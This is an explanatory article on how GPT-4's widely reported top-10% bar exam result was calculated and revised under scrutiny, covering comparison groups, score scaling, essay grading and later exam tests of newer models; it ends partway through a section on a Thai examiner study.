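# How headline professional-exam results for language models were revised under scrutiny

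## What was announced, and how are these exams scored?

On March 14, 2023, the AI company OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that most US states require of law graduates before they may practice. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-4*, describes the result as "a score around the top 10% of test takers" and places the company's previous model, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) as 298 out of 400, which OpenAI estimated as about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5's as 213, about the 10th. Fortune (2023) reported the top-10% claim the same day.

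OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a legal technology center at Stanford, ran the bar exam, and Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe the work in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Casetext had a commercial interest in the outcome because its legal assistant, launched two weeks earlier, ran on GPT-4, as the legal journalist Ambrogi reported at the time. "Simulated" means that the model did not take the exam at a real sitting. The team gave it a full-length practice version of the multiple-choice part, made up of official past questions, and the essay questions and practical tasks from July 2022, which many state bars post online. Katz and colleagues report a score of about 297, one point lower than OpenAI's, and either score would pass in every state that uses the exam.

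GPT-4 is several generations old as of late 2026, so neither its 298 points nor any later correction to its ranking indicates what current models can do.

The announcement came at the end of a short run of exam results, and the first reanalysis followed about two months later.

- December 29, 2022: Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, report that GPT-3.5 does not yet pass the bar's multiple-choice part, with 50.3% correct on the best prompt they tried.
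- February 9, 2023: Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, report that ChatGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, comes "at or near the passing threshold" of the US medical licensing exam.
- March 14, 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 and reports the bar result.
- May 18, 2023: Martínez (2023), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argues that the 90th percentile is too high.

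The bar figure had looked odd next to the rest of OpenAI's results, as Martínez (2024) points out in the journal version of that paper. OpenAI had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on more than thirty exams. From the older model to the newer one, the estimated percentile rose by about 80 points on the bar exam but by less than 50 on the LSAT, the law school admissions test. Half of the UBE is writing, and GPT-4 had done poorly on other exams that involve writing. Both models scored at about the 54th percentile on the essay section of the GRE, the graduate school admissions test. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which high school students take, GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. These results don't prove the bar estimate wrong, since exams differ in what graders reward and in who takes them, but they were a reason to look at how the estimate was made.

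### What the model receives and returns

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a document by training on a very large body of text. After this training, the model may continue a question in ways far from what the user wanted, so OpenAI trains it again, rewarding answers people prefer. The second round makes the model easier to steer but barely changes its exam results. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before the second round and 74.0% after it on the multiple-choice sections OpenAI used for the comparison.

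The prompt is the text the model receives, including instructions and any worked examples. A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt has a few. Researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. At zero, the model should return the same answer every time, and at higher values its answers vary.

For the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, a simple prompt is an instruction followed by the question. Bommarito and Katz reproduce a public sample question in which a man sues a railroad after a train hits his car at an unguarded crossing. A major issue is whether the train sounded its whistle. A woman who has lived nearby for 15 years did not see the accident, but she will testify that the train always whistles there when she is home. The candidate must decide whether her testimony is admissible. Two options say "no" and two say "yes",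 each with a different legal reason, so a candidate who correctly guesses yes or no can still pick the wrong answer. The researchers sent the model questions like this one and used a script to extract the chosen letter from its reply.

### From raw marks to 400 points

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the UBE, which states first gave in February 2011. The exam takes twelve hours over two days, with writing on the first day and multiple-choice questions on the second.

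| Part | What candidates do | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical writing tasks, with the legal materials supplied | 3 hours | 80 |

The points in the last column are scaled scores, which NCBE converts from raw marks so that results from easier and harder sittings are comparable. The conversion differs between the two halves of the exam, which matters when the test-taker is a model.

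Only 175 of the MBE's 200 questions count toward the score, and NCBE uses the other 25 to try out new material. Reshetar (2023), NCBE's director of assessment and research, gives the scale as running from about 40 to 200. The conversion from raw to scaled scores relies on equating, for which NCBE includes in each new exam a small set of questions that earlier candidates have answered. If this year's candidates do better on those questions, they are a stronger group, and their scaled scores as a group should be higher. If they do equally well on the old questions but worse on the new ones, the new questions are harder, and the conversion adjusts for that. Nobody can therefore know in advance how many right answers will yield a given scaled score, as NCBE explains in *How is the MBE Scored?* As a rough guide, Bommarito and Katz say a raw mark of about 60% corresponds to a scaled score of about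 133.

Essays do not allow this, because there are few of them and candidates remember them, so NCBE cannot use the same ones twice. Graders in each state mark the answers, for instance from 1 to 6, and the marks then go through a second procedure, scaling. Case (2020), a former director of testing at NCBE, sets out the steps. They give the essay marks the same average and the same standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) as the MBE scores of the same candidates:

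scaled essay score = MBE average + MBE standard deviation × (raw mark − essay average) ÷ essay standard deviation

In Case's example, 15 candidates have raw essay totals that average 40, with a standard deviation of 5.2, and MBE scores that average 140, with a standard deviation of 15. A candidate with a raw total of 29 is 2.1 standard deviations below the essay average, so their scaled score is about 108, which is the same number of standard deviations below the MBE average. Scaling does not change the order of the candidates.

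So a scaled essay score depends on the essay marks and MBE scores of everyone else who took the exam in that state at that time. When a research team marks only a model's essays, there are no other candidates to compare them with, so anyone who reports a scaled score must take an average and a spread from another source or assume a conversion.

The two halves then add up to a total out of 400. OpenAI's 298 consists of 158 on the MBE and 140 on the written parts, according to Martínez. Each state sets its own pass mark, and in February 2023 these ranged from 260 to 273, according to Reshetar. New York and Illinois pass candidates at 266. There is generally no minimum for either half, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. With 158 points from the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 needed only 115 of the 200 written points to pass in the strictest state. The claim that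 it passed is therefore much more secure than the claim about its rank, because if its written score was 20 points too high, it would still have passed everywhere but its percentile would drop.

States are phasing out the exam, and more are moving to its successor, the NextGen bar exam, between 2026 and 2028, according to Foster and Gutowski's *Breaking the Cycle*.

### The medical exam

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three Steps, spread over several years of training. The *Overview* in the USMLE's 2021 bulletin for candidates gives their formats.

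Medical students typically take Step 1 after two years of study. It is a one-day exam with about 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences behind medicine. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK), usually taken in the fourth year, has about 318 questions on caring for patients under supervision. Doctors take Step 3, which covers unsupervised practice, after some months of postgraduate training. It lasts two days and combines about 412 multiple-choice questions with 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case.

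Candidates typically need to answer about 60% of questions correctly to pass, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*, though the exact share varies by Step and by version of the exam. Kung and colleagues compared ChatGPT with that threshold using sample questions from the USMLE website. Other researchers have used MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the same style. In both cases the model answers only written questions, so a headline about a model "passing the USMLE" refers to a test without the Step 3 simulations. Kung and colleagues also excluded every question with an image.

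### Pass marks and percentiles

A pass mark is a fixed point on the score scale. According to the Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101*, candidates pass the bar exam if their scaled score is at or above the passing score, and otherwise fail. There is no quota, so in principle the candidates at a sitting could all pass or all fail.

A percentile is the percentage of a group of test-takers who scored lower, so it has meaning only when that group, called the comparison group here, is named. For example, the USMLE program's guidelines for reading scores place a 240 on Step 2 CK at the 26th percentile because 26% of the comparison group scored below 240. That group is the 69,661 first-time takers from accredited US and Canadian medical schools who tested between July 2021 and June 2024. It excludes people retaking the exam and graduates of schools elsewhere, and including either could change the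 percentile for the same score.

Small differences in score also change percentiles a lot in the middle of the range, where most candidates are. In the same table, a score of 240 is at the 26th percentile and a score of 250 is at the 50th, a difference of 24 percentile points for ten points on a 300-point scale. The USMLE program puts the measurement error of a Step 2 CK score at about 5 points, so a candidate whose true level is 245 will score between 240 and 250 about two times in three. That error can change a pass or fail result only if the candidate is close to the passing score.

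The UBE has no official table of this kind, because NCBE does not publish percentiles and the states almost always report only how many candidates passed. OpenAI's phrase "test takers" did not identify a comparison group, and the percentile depends heavily on which group is used. Martínez estimates that a score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and about the 48th percentile of candidates who passed.

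Examiners don't publish ranks because a license doesn't depend on them. Licensing protects the public by keeping out people who are not ready for entry-level practice, as AccessLex's *Testing Basics* explains, so an examiner needs to know only whether a candidate meets the minimum, not how far above it they score. Reshetar names precision around the passing range as a major concern in designing the NextGen scale, because the exam is used to pass or fail people. The USMLE program went further and stopped giving scores for Step 1. Since January 26, 2022, candidates who pass see only the word "Pass". The change was meant to curb what USMLE calls "secondary uses" of the score and keep the exam for its main purpose, determining eligibility for a license. A claim that a model beat 90% of candidates also puts an exam to a secondary use, and that exam's makers publish no ranking.

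Researchers who re-examined the 2023 results checked who was in the comparison group, since OpenAI's percentile depended on it. They examined how the essays were graded, because UBE states have to train their graders and calibrate them by having them practice until they apply the same standards. They searched for contamination, meaning exam questions or close versions of them in the training data, which would let a model repeat an answer it had already seen. They also varied the prompt to see how much of a score depended on the wording and settings a research team had chosen.

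## Where did the 90th percentile come from, and what replaced it?

OpenAI's technical report gives no source for its estimate that GPT-4 outscored about 90% of bar candidates. Martínez searched the report and OpenAI's website for one. In an appendix, OpenAI explains how it arrived at percentiles for the SAT, the GRE and several other exams. For the rest, it mentions "official score distributions" and lists references, but none covers the UBE, which has no published distribution. The only other relevant text in the report is a line thanking Casetext and CodeX for running the exam.

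Those collaborators, Katz and colleagues, do briefly describe a method in the March 2023 draft of their paper. They concentrate on the score of 297 and give an overall percentile once, in a footnote on page 10 for readers who may find UBE scores hard to interpret. They used "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", on which ChatGPT would be below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 would be "approaching the 90th percentile". In the footnote, they do not name the state or date of the exam, and say only that the chart is "generally available online".

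Until 2019, Illinois published percentile charts for its own bar exam. Candidates in other states used them to estimate where they stood, because the Illinois exam was similar to the UBE. Illinois adopted the UBE in July 2019 and stopped publishing the charts, so the February 2019 chart was the most recent available. According to Martínez, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile on that chart and 300 is at the 90th. A score of 297 would therefore be at about the 88th or 89th, which fits "approaching the 90th" well. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) also names the February 2019 Illinois exam as the benchmark the researchers cited.

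The footnote's other number was less accurate, because GPT-3.5's score of 213 is at about the 2nd percentile on the same chart. "Below the 10th" was true, but OpenAI gave the figure as about the 10th, which makes the older model look better than it does on the chart.

### From a footnote to a headline

According to *Just the Beginning*, a news item from Chicago-Kent, the law school where Katz teaches, the researchers released their paper on March 14, 2023, as part of the GPT-4 launch event. The footnote and OpenAI's claim therefore became public on the same day, and it is unclear who first worked out the number. Most readers saw the number without the footnote's qualifications.

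OpenAI's technical report took a score described as "approaching the 90th percentile" on one chart and reported it as about the 90th. OpenAI also described its exam percentiles in general as "conservative", meaning it reported the lower end of the possible range. This makes sense for an exam with an official percentile table, where a score may cover a band of percentiles. The bar exam has no such table, and the February chart was close to the most favorable comparison available.

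The next day, Illinois Tech, Chicago-Kent's parent university, put out a press release on the work of Katz and colleagues, reporting that GPT-4 scored 75% on the bar exam, above an average of 68% and "good enough to place in the 90th percentile". But both percentages are shares of correct answers on the multiple-choice part alone, while the 90th percentile was for the whole exam, including the essays. Readers would reasonably conclude from the release that answering 75% of the questions correctly puts a candidate in the top tenth.

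The trade press stayed closer to the footnote's wording. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the word "nearing", though the percentile had moved from page 10 to the headline. The *Uniform Bar Exam* page on LLM Stats, a website that collects AI test results, lists only GPT-4, with a score of 90.0%. That figure is its percentile. GPT-4's actual mark was 298 out of 400, or 74.5%.

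### Why a February chart is misleading

States give the bar exam in February and July. Most law students graduate in spring and take it in July, and most February candidates are people who failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, according to figures Martínez collected from the examiners.

Repeat candidates do much worse than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. The overall pass rate was 43% that February and 68% in July.

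On the two Illinois charts, the same score earns a lower percentile in July than in February. The median score was about 264 in February 2019 and about 282 on the most recent July chart, from 2018. A score of 280 beats 73% of the February candidates but only 48% of the July candidates, and a score of 300 beats 90% in February and 70% in July. GPT-4's 298 drops from about the 90th percentile to about the 68th. It would have needed 320 points to reach the 90th percentile in July.

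The February number is accurate. GPT-4 would have outscored about nine in ten of the people on that chart, who did take a bar exam. But calling them "test takers" without further description suggests the usual candidate, who had not failed the exam seven months earlier.

### GPT-4 against four groups

After comparing GPT-4 with all July candidates, Martínez estimated its rank among first-time candidates only. About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeating the exam, and they score 16 points lower on the multiple-choice part than first-time candidates do. Including them counts some people more than once, always among the lower scores. He then narrowed the group to those who passed, on the grounds that a claim about matching lawyers should compare the model with people who can become lawyers.

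| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written parts (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois chart | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois chart | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates, estimated | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed, estimated | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. Its multiple-choice score is well above the middle of every comparison group, but its percentile on the written section falls from the 69th to the 15th. Its 140 points on that section were only a little below average for first-time candidates, but few people who pass the bar score much lower. The written percentiles also depend on the 140 points being right, and there are separate reasons to doubt how the researchers marked the essays.

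The correction also lowers GPT-3.5's rank, to about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates. By this measure, GPT-4 gained about 60 percentile points over GPT-3.5, rather than the 80 that OpenAI reported. This is still more than it gained on the LSAT, and Martínez rightly calls the improvement impressive.

### How the estimate works

The first two rows of the table come directly from the Illinois charts. No chart exists for first-time candidates or for those who passed, so Martínez reconstructed the spread of their scores. He assumed they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by only its average and standard deviation.

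For the average, he started from NCBE's figure for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice part, 143.8. Because of scaling, he used 143.8 for the written half as well:

average total = 143.8 + 143.8 = 287.6

NCBE publishes no standard deviation for UBE totals. Martínez inferred one from New York, which has more candidates than any other jurisdiction and a pass mark of 266. If the share of first-time candidates who fail is known, the bell curve gives the number of standard deviations (z) that 266 must be from the average, and so

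standard deviation = (266 − 287.6) ÷ z

His table of percentiles implies a result of about 35 points. This corresponds to about 27% of New York's first-time candidates failing. GPT-4's place among first-time candidates is then

(298 − 287.6) ÷ 35 = 0.30

On a normal curve, 61.7% of people score lower than 0.30 standard deviations above the average. That is the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On the same curve they are 30.7% of first-time candidates, which leaves 69.3%. The people who passed but scored below GPT-4 are those between 270 and 298:

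(0.617 − 0.307) ÷ 0.693 = 0.447

Martínez puts this at the 45th percentile in his results section and main table, but at the 48th in his abstract and discussion. The calculation supports the 45th. His table gives the 48th for a score of 300, so he may have rounded the score up in the abstract and discussion. The difference is small, but people repeat the abstract's number. Barros, Moore and Barros-King's *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, for instance, gives the 48th.

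For the written half alone, Martínez used a standard deviation of about 18 points, taken from the published July distribution of multiple-choice scores. GPT-4's score of 140 was 0.21 standard deviations below the average of 143.8, which put it at the 42nd percentile. Martínez then removed everyone with fewer than 135 written points, half of 270, and GPT-4 fell to the 15th percentile among those who remained.

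Journalists also misreported some of these figures. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* put GPT-4's essay score at the 15th percentile among first-time candidates, but Martínez calculated that figure for candidates who passed. Among first-time candidates, the essay score was at the 42nd percentile.

### How well does the estimate hold up?

Martínez drew several of his inputs from groups other than the one he was estimating. He combined a national average with one state's pass rate, and took the spread of first-time candidates' multiple-choice scores from a July group that includes repeaters. Jurisdictions also define "first-time" differently, according to NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026).

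Still, changing the standard deviation has little effect on the overall result, because GPT-4's score of 298 is only about 10 points above the average. With a standard deviation of 30 instead of 35, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates, and with 40 it would be at the 60th. The estimate among those who passed is somewhat more sensitive, ranging from the 49th percentile to the 41st.

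A standard deviation of 35 may be slightly too high. If each half of the exam has a standard deviation of about 18, the total's can reach 35 only if candidates rank in almost the same order on both halves. Candidates who are good at multiple-choice questions and weak at essays, or the reverse, would narrow the spread of the totals. With a correlation of 0.7 between the halves, the standard deviation would be about 33. GPT-4 would still be at the 62nd percentile, but would move up about two places among those who passed.

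A better test is whether the estimate agrees with the Illinois July chart, which doesn't depend on a bell curve at all. The estimate covers first-time candidates and the chart covers everyone, so the repeaters have to go back in. Suppose they score 16 points lower on each half, for an average total of 255.6, with the same spread. GPT-4 would beat about 89% of them. July candidates are 77% first-time and 23% repeating, which gives

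0.77 × 0.617 + 0.23 × 0.887 = 0.68

That is the 68th percentile, the same as on the chart. The data are too rough to expect an exact match, because the chart is from 2018 and covers one state's exam, which was similar but not identical to the UBE. But the two estimates agree even though they use largely separate data.

The May 2023 preprint of the analysis supports the same conclusion. In it, Martínez estimated the standard deviation from the Illinois July chart instead of New York's pass rate, and put GPT-4 at about the 63rd percentile of first-time candidates.

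The estimates for the written half are weaker. Scaling makes the multiple-choice and written averages equal across all of a state's candidates, but not necessarily among first-time candidates. Martínez argues that his assumption is, if anything, generous to GPT-4, because a score of 145 on the July chart is at the 61st percentile for multiple choice and the 59th for essays, but a two-point difference is weak evidence.

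The cut at 135 is the least convincing step. It treats everyone with fewer than 135 written points as having failed the whole exam, but a candidate with 130 written points and 150 from multiple choice passes comfortably. Martínez concedes that the assumption is implausible but argues that the errors on the two halves should cancel out, which they may not. The cut wrongly excludes people who passed despite weak essays, and this makes GPT-4's essays look worse. Including them, and again assuming a correlation of 0.7, would put GPT-4's written score at about the 19th percentile of those who passed, instead of the 15th. GPT-4 would still rank low, but the 15th percentile is not a precise figure.

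None of this comes close to supporting the original claim. On Martínez's curve, a first-time candidate needs about 332 points to reach the 90th percentile, 34 more than GPT-4 scored. For GPT-4's score to reach that percentile, the average first-time candidate would have to score about 253, which is below the pass mark in every state that uses the exam.

### Which group is the right one?

Which figure should replace the 90th percentile depends on the comparison being made. OpenAI wrote about "test takers", so the most direct correction is the July figure, the 68th percentile. First-time takers are a better group for comparing the model with people coming out of law school, and among them it scored at about the 62nd. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) quotes Martínez as calling first-time takers the most accurate comparison, or those who pass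 if the aim is to compare the model with actual lawyers.

Comparing GPT-4 only with people who passed can make an adequate score look poor. Because this group excludes everyone below 270, scores near the pass mark rank near the bottom. A candidate with 272 points is at about the 3rd percentile of those who passed but is still entitled to a license. GPT-4's rank at the 45th percentile means it was a fairly typical passing candidate, and "below average" makes that result sound worse than it was.

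Martínez also points out that candidates have little reason to score far above the pass mark. He compares the bar exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. Someone who can run that fast may not train to run faster, in which case their time shows only that they trained enough to pass. If many bar candidates stop studying once they feel safe, their scores understate what they could do, and a model that outscores them has beaten people who weren't aiming for their highest possible score. This problem affects all of these rankings, including his own, and no choice of comparison group fixes it. It is another reason to put more weight on the pass than on the rank.

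### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the reanalysis. They told Reuters at the end of May 2023 that they stood by their conclusions and by the 90th percentile, though they agreed with Martínez that converting scores to percentiles is difficult without official score distributions. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" called the 90th percentile conservative for two reasons. It had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores, so the model's real total might be higher than 297. It had also compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the pandemic. The paper cited anecdotal evidence that law students learned less during the pandemic, so a later group would presumably have been easier to beat.

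Neither reason addresses Martínez's objection, which was about February and July. Both charts predate the pandemic (his July chart is from 2018), so choosing a pre-pandemic group cannot explain the gap between the 90th and the 68th percentile. More generous marking of the essays would have had to raise the written score by about 23 points, from 140 to about 163, to bring the total from 297 to the 320 that the July chart requires. The marking may have been strict, but that is a very large correction, and an unusual one to expect readers to make for themselves.

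Katz and Bommarito also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of the paper, which appeared in April 2024. In its main text, Katz and colleagues again report 297 points and a pass "by a significant margin". As in the draft's main text, they give no percentile for the exam as a whole. They list Martínez's preprint among their references but do not answer his argument about February candidates in the main text.

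The dispute ended without an agreed percentile. Neither side disputes GPT-4's multiple-choice result, which Martínez reproduced almost exactly, or that a score of 297 passes. Martínez has a much stronger case on the percentile because he names his groups and shows his calculation, and the reply does not refute his main objection.

### Bar scores of current models

GPT-4's rank is now a historical question. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (March 2026) reports some of the most recent bar results. The company behind DescrybeLM, a legal AI system, tested it and three general-purpose models on the 200 questions of NCBE's full-length multiple-choice practice exam. In 2023, Katz and colleagues used a practice exam of the same name, and GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly.

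| Model | Correct answers out of 200 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| DescrybeLM | 200 | 100% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 187 | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 184 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 177 | 88.5% |

The company clearly stood to benefit from a good result in the first row. The other three rows are more informative because it had no reason to inflate its competitors' results. However, the questions have been on sale for years, so any of the models may have seen them in training.

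These results include no percentile or human comparison group, but Martínez's conversions allow a rough percentile estimate for the multiple-choice half. On his conversions, 75.6% correct is a scaled score of about 158, and 79.5% is about 164. If scaled scores keep rising at that rate, 88.5% is about 178, or about the 97th percentile of first-time candidates on his table. The top-10% claim, which was wrong for GPT-4 on the whole exam, is therefore very likely right for all three of these models on the multiple-choice questions, even against first-time candidates, who are a much stronger group than the February candidates.

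The answer for the whole exam depends on the essays, which the test left out. A model with 178 points from multiple choice and GPT-4's 140 from the written parts would score 318, at about the 81st percentile of first-time candidates. It would need about 154 written points to reach the 90th. Newer models probably write better answers. Barros and colleagues found in August 2024 that GPT-4 did poorly on law school essay questions. A year later, they ran preliminary tests of GPT-5 and reported a marked improvement on both essay and multiple-choice questions, but law school grades do not convert to UBE points.

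Even newer models, from the second half of 2026, appear on other legal tests. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranking, which covers a wide range of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. These scores are percentages of correct answers on tasks that are not a bar exam, so they cannot be compared with GPT-4's 298 points or converted into a rank among candidates.

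The group of human test-takers used to compute a bar percentile for a current model is also changing. NCBE reports that 44,472 people took the multiple-choice exam in July 2026, about 5% fewer than a year earlier, and that the average scaled score fell from 142.4 to 140.7. By then, ten jurisdictions had switched to the NextGen exam, which is scored from 500 to 750. NCBE warns against comparing NextGen scores with those on the old 400-point scale.

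## Were the essays graded as a candidate's would be?

GPT-4 earned 140 of its 298 bar exam points on the written half. Its answers there were graded by two members of the research team, a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, rather than by bar examiners.

Katz and colleagues used the six July 2022 essay questions, which covered evidence, contracts, corporations, trusts, civil procedure and real property. The two practical tasks required memos, one on a family law dispute in which the laws of two states might apply and the other on criminal law and legal ethics.

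GPT-4 received the questions in a slightly different form from the one candidates see. A bar essay question consists of a story followed by several sub-questions, and a candidate has about half an hour to answer them all. The team tried various formats and found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave more detailed answers when they received one sub-question at a time. So the team sent the story with the first sub-question, lightly reworded into a complete sentence, then the story with the second, and so on. They split the practical tasks in the same way and moved the instructions to the end of the prompt, after the legal materials. The family law task took four runs.

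The rewording probably made little difference. The splitting gave the model an advantage, because it could write a full answer to each point and could not overlook one, while a candidate has to divide the time among them.

The two graders compared the answers with "representative good answers", real candidates' answers that state bars publish. They debated each answer and agreed on a mark out of six, trying to be "somewhat conservative". They then showed selected samples to peers, whose assessments were as high or higher.

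| Question | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Essay: evidence | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Essay: contracts | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Essay: corporations | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Essay: trusts | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Essay: civil procedure | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Essay: real property | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Practical task: family law | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Practical task: criminal law and ethics | 4.1 | 2.5 |

GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on the essays and about 4.2 on the practical tasks. Most states use a six-point scale, on which four is generally a passing mark.

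The graders judged more than length and polish. On the first part of the evidence question, they marked ChatGPT down for missing one of the four conditions for admitting an expert's testimony, though it wrote slightly more than GPT-4. They also recorded serious errors by GPT-4. It had trouble working out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, gave a wrong answer about a federal court's jurisdiction after a new party joined a case, and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many law students also get wrong.

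### From 4.2 out of 6 to 140 out of 200

In their main text, Katz and colleagues do not give a formula for turning these marks into exam points. The numbers they published fit a straight proportion:

essays: 4.2 ÷ 6 × 120 = 84

practical tasks: 4.2 ÷ 6 × 80 = 56

Those match the reported points, which add up to 140. The same calculation gives ChatGPT's reported points, 60 for the essays (from an average of 3.0) and 37 for the practical tasks (from 2.8). All four figures fit a straight proportion, which suggests that the averages were converted this way.

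A state bar would scale the marks instead, so the points for a 4.2 would depend on how its other candidates had done. Suppose those candidates average 140 on the multiple-choice half, with a standard deviation of 18, and their essay marks average 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. GPT-4's written score would then be

140 + 18 × (4.2 − 3.8) ÷ 0.6 = 152

If the candidates' essays averaged 4.4 instead, the same marks would earn GPT-4 only 134. With the 157 multiple-choice points that Katz and colleagues report, its total would be 309 in the first case and 291 in the second. Both totals pass comfortably, but they fall at about the 81st and 60th percentiles on the Illinois July chart. These essay averages are invented, since the real ones for July 2022 would have to come from a state, but they show that the missing step could have changed GPT-4's rank substantially in either direction.

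The straight proportion works reasonably well near the pass mark. A candidate with a four on every answer would get about 133 of the 200 written points. Doubling that gives 267, which is within the range of the states' pass marks. The proportion is therefore a sensible shortcut for deciding whether GPT-4 passed, though it is poor for ranking GPT-4 against other candidates.

### What bar examiners do differently

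Martínez objects that, unlike official bar graders, the people who graded the essays had no rubric, no training in bar grading and no proper calibration.

For every question, NCBE gives graders a point sheet listing the issues and analysis the drafters expect from a candidate. For the essays, it also gives guidelines for telling stronger answers from weaker ones. Katz and colleagues report using published good answers but do not mention a rubric. Maryland's bar examiners, who released those answers, say they are not average passing answers and not necessarily perfect. It is unclear what marks they received, so a grader who decides that GPT-4's essay is nearly as good as one of them does not know whether it deserves a four or a five.

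Official graders also go through standard training before marking. Martínez accepts that the two members of the research team were experts in law, but they reported no experience with this marking scale. An experienced lawyer can tell that an analysis is wrong without knowing how many points a bar examiner would deduct.

Next, all the graders in a jurisdiction calibrate their marking on the same 30 essays of varying quality, without knowing who wrote them. They rank the essays, assign marks, and check that everyone gives the same mark to essays of similar quality. Katz and colleagues' graders agreed on their marks in discussion, so the final marks don't show how far apart the graders were at first. Their peers were a partial check. The draft paper, as quoted by Martínez, calls the peers' samples "blinded", but the peers saw only a selection and, as far as the paper shows, had no rubric either.

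Katz and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that they could not replicate the official process, and they posted all the answers and marks online so that readers could judge for themselves. They argue that the marking is unlikely to be wrong enough to change their conclusion that GPT-4 passed.

"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" is right that the model passed, and Martínez largely agrees. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270, and he says the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to erase that margin. If points are proportional to essay marks, 28 points equals 0.84 of a mark on every answer, so the graders would have had to give 4.2 to work that deserved less than 3.4.

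GPT-4's rank is much more fragile. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would drop GPT-4 from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates on that half of the exam, and from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. Nine points is only about a quarter of a mark per answer, and two people marking without a rubric could easily differ by that much. On the whole exam, GPT-4 would fall from the 62nd to about the 52nd percentile of first-time candidates.

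He adds that the essays would be below the 5th percentile of candidates who passed. This figure means little, because he sets the passing cutoff at 135 written points, so a score of 131 is necessarily below everyone in that group.

### When official examiners mark a model's answers

Neither side had bar examiners re-mark GPT-4's essays. Researchers in Poland and Thailand have since given newer models' answers to the people who mark the real exams there.

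In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must already have passed a professional legal exam, such as the one for judges or attorneys. After a multiple-choice test, they have two hours to write a judgment in an invented case. The team gave the models the exam after the candidates had finished, under the same time limits and without having seen the questions in advance, and submitted the output of a single run. The models could search a collection of statutes, commentary and past rulings, while the candidates had to rely on memory.

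The official committee marked the judgments by its usual standards. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and a judgment with a fundamental error would fail regardless of its score. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 37, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet got 30, and Bielik, a small open Polish model, got 8. All three also made fundamental errors. Claude cited articles that do not exist, Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding, and GPT-4.1, in the committee's words, "invented a problem not present in the case". All three received zero for their use of legal provisions.

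The models had done far better on multiple choice. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the questions correctly and Bielik 70%. Claude got 20 out of 30 right before it ran out of time, because Anthropic limits how fast users can send requests. GPT-4 also did better on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, but by a much smaller margin.

The committee observed that the judgments looked correct at first glance even to the examiners, who found the faults only when they read closely. This bears directly on how GPT-4's essays were marked. A point sheet forces close reading because the grader has to find each required step in the answer, whereas comparing an essay with a good one leaves more room for style to affect the grade. Katz and colleagues' notes on individual answers suggest that they did read closely, but nobody with a point sheet confirmed it.

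The Polish committee marked the models' papers after the real exam was over, so its members may well have known that models had written them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by using a mock Thai bar exam, held in early 2026 with 42 law students and practitioners and eight models. The team copied the models' answers into the same booklets the candidates used and shuffled all the booklets together, and nobody told the examiners that any of the answers came from a model.

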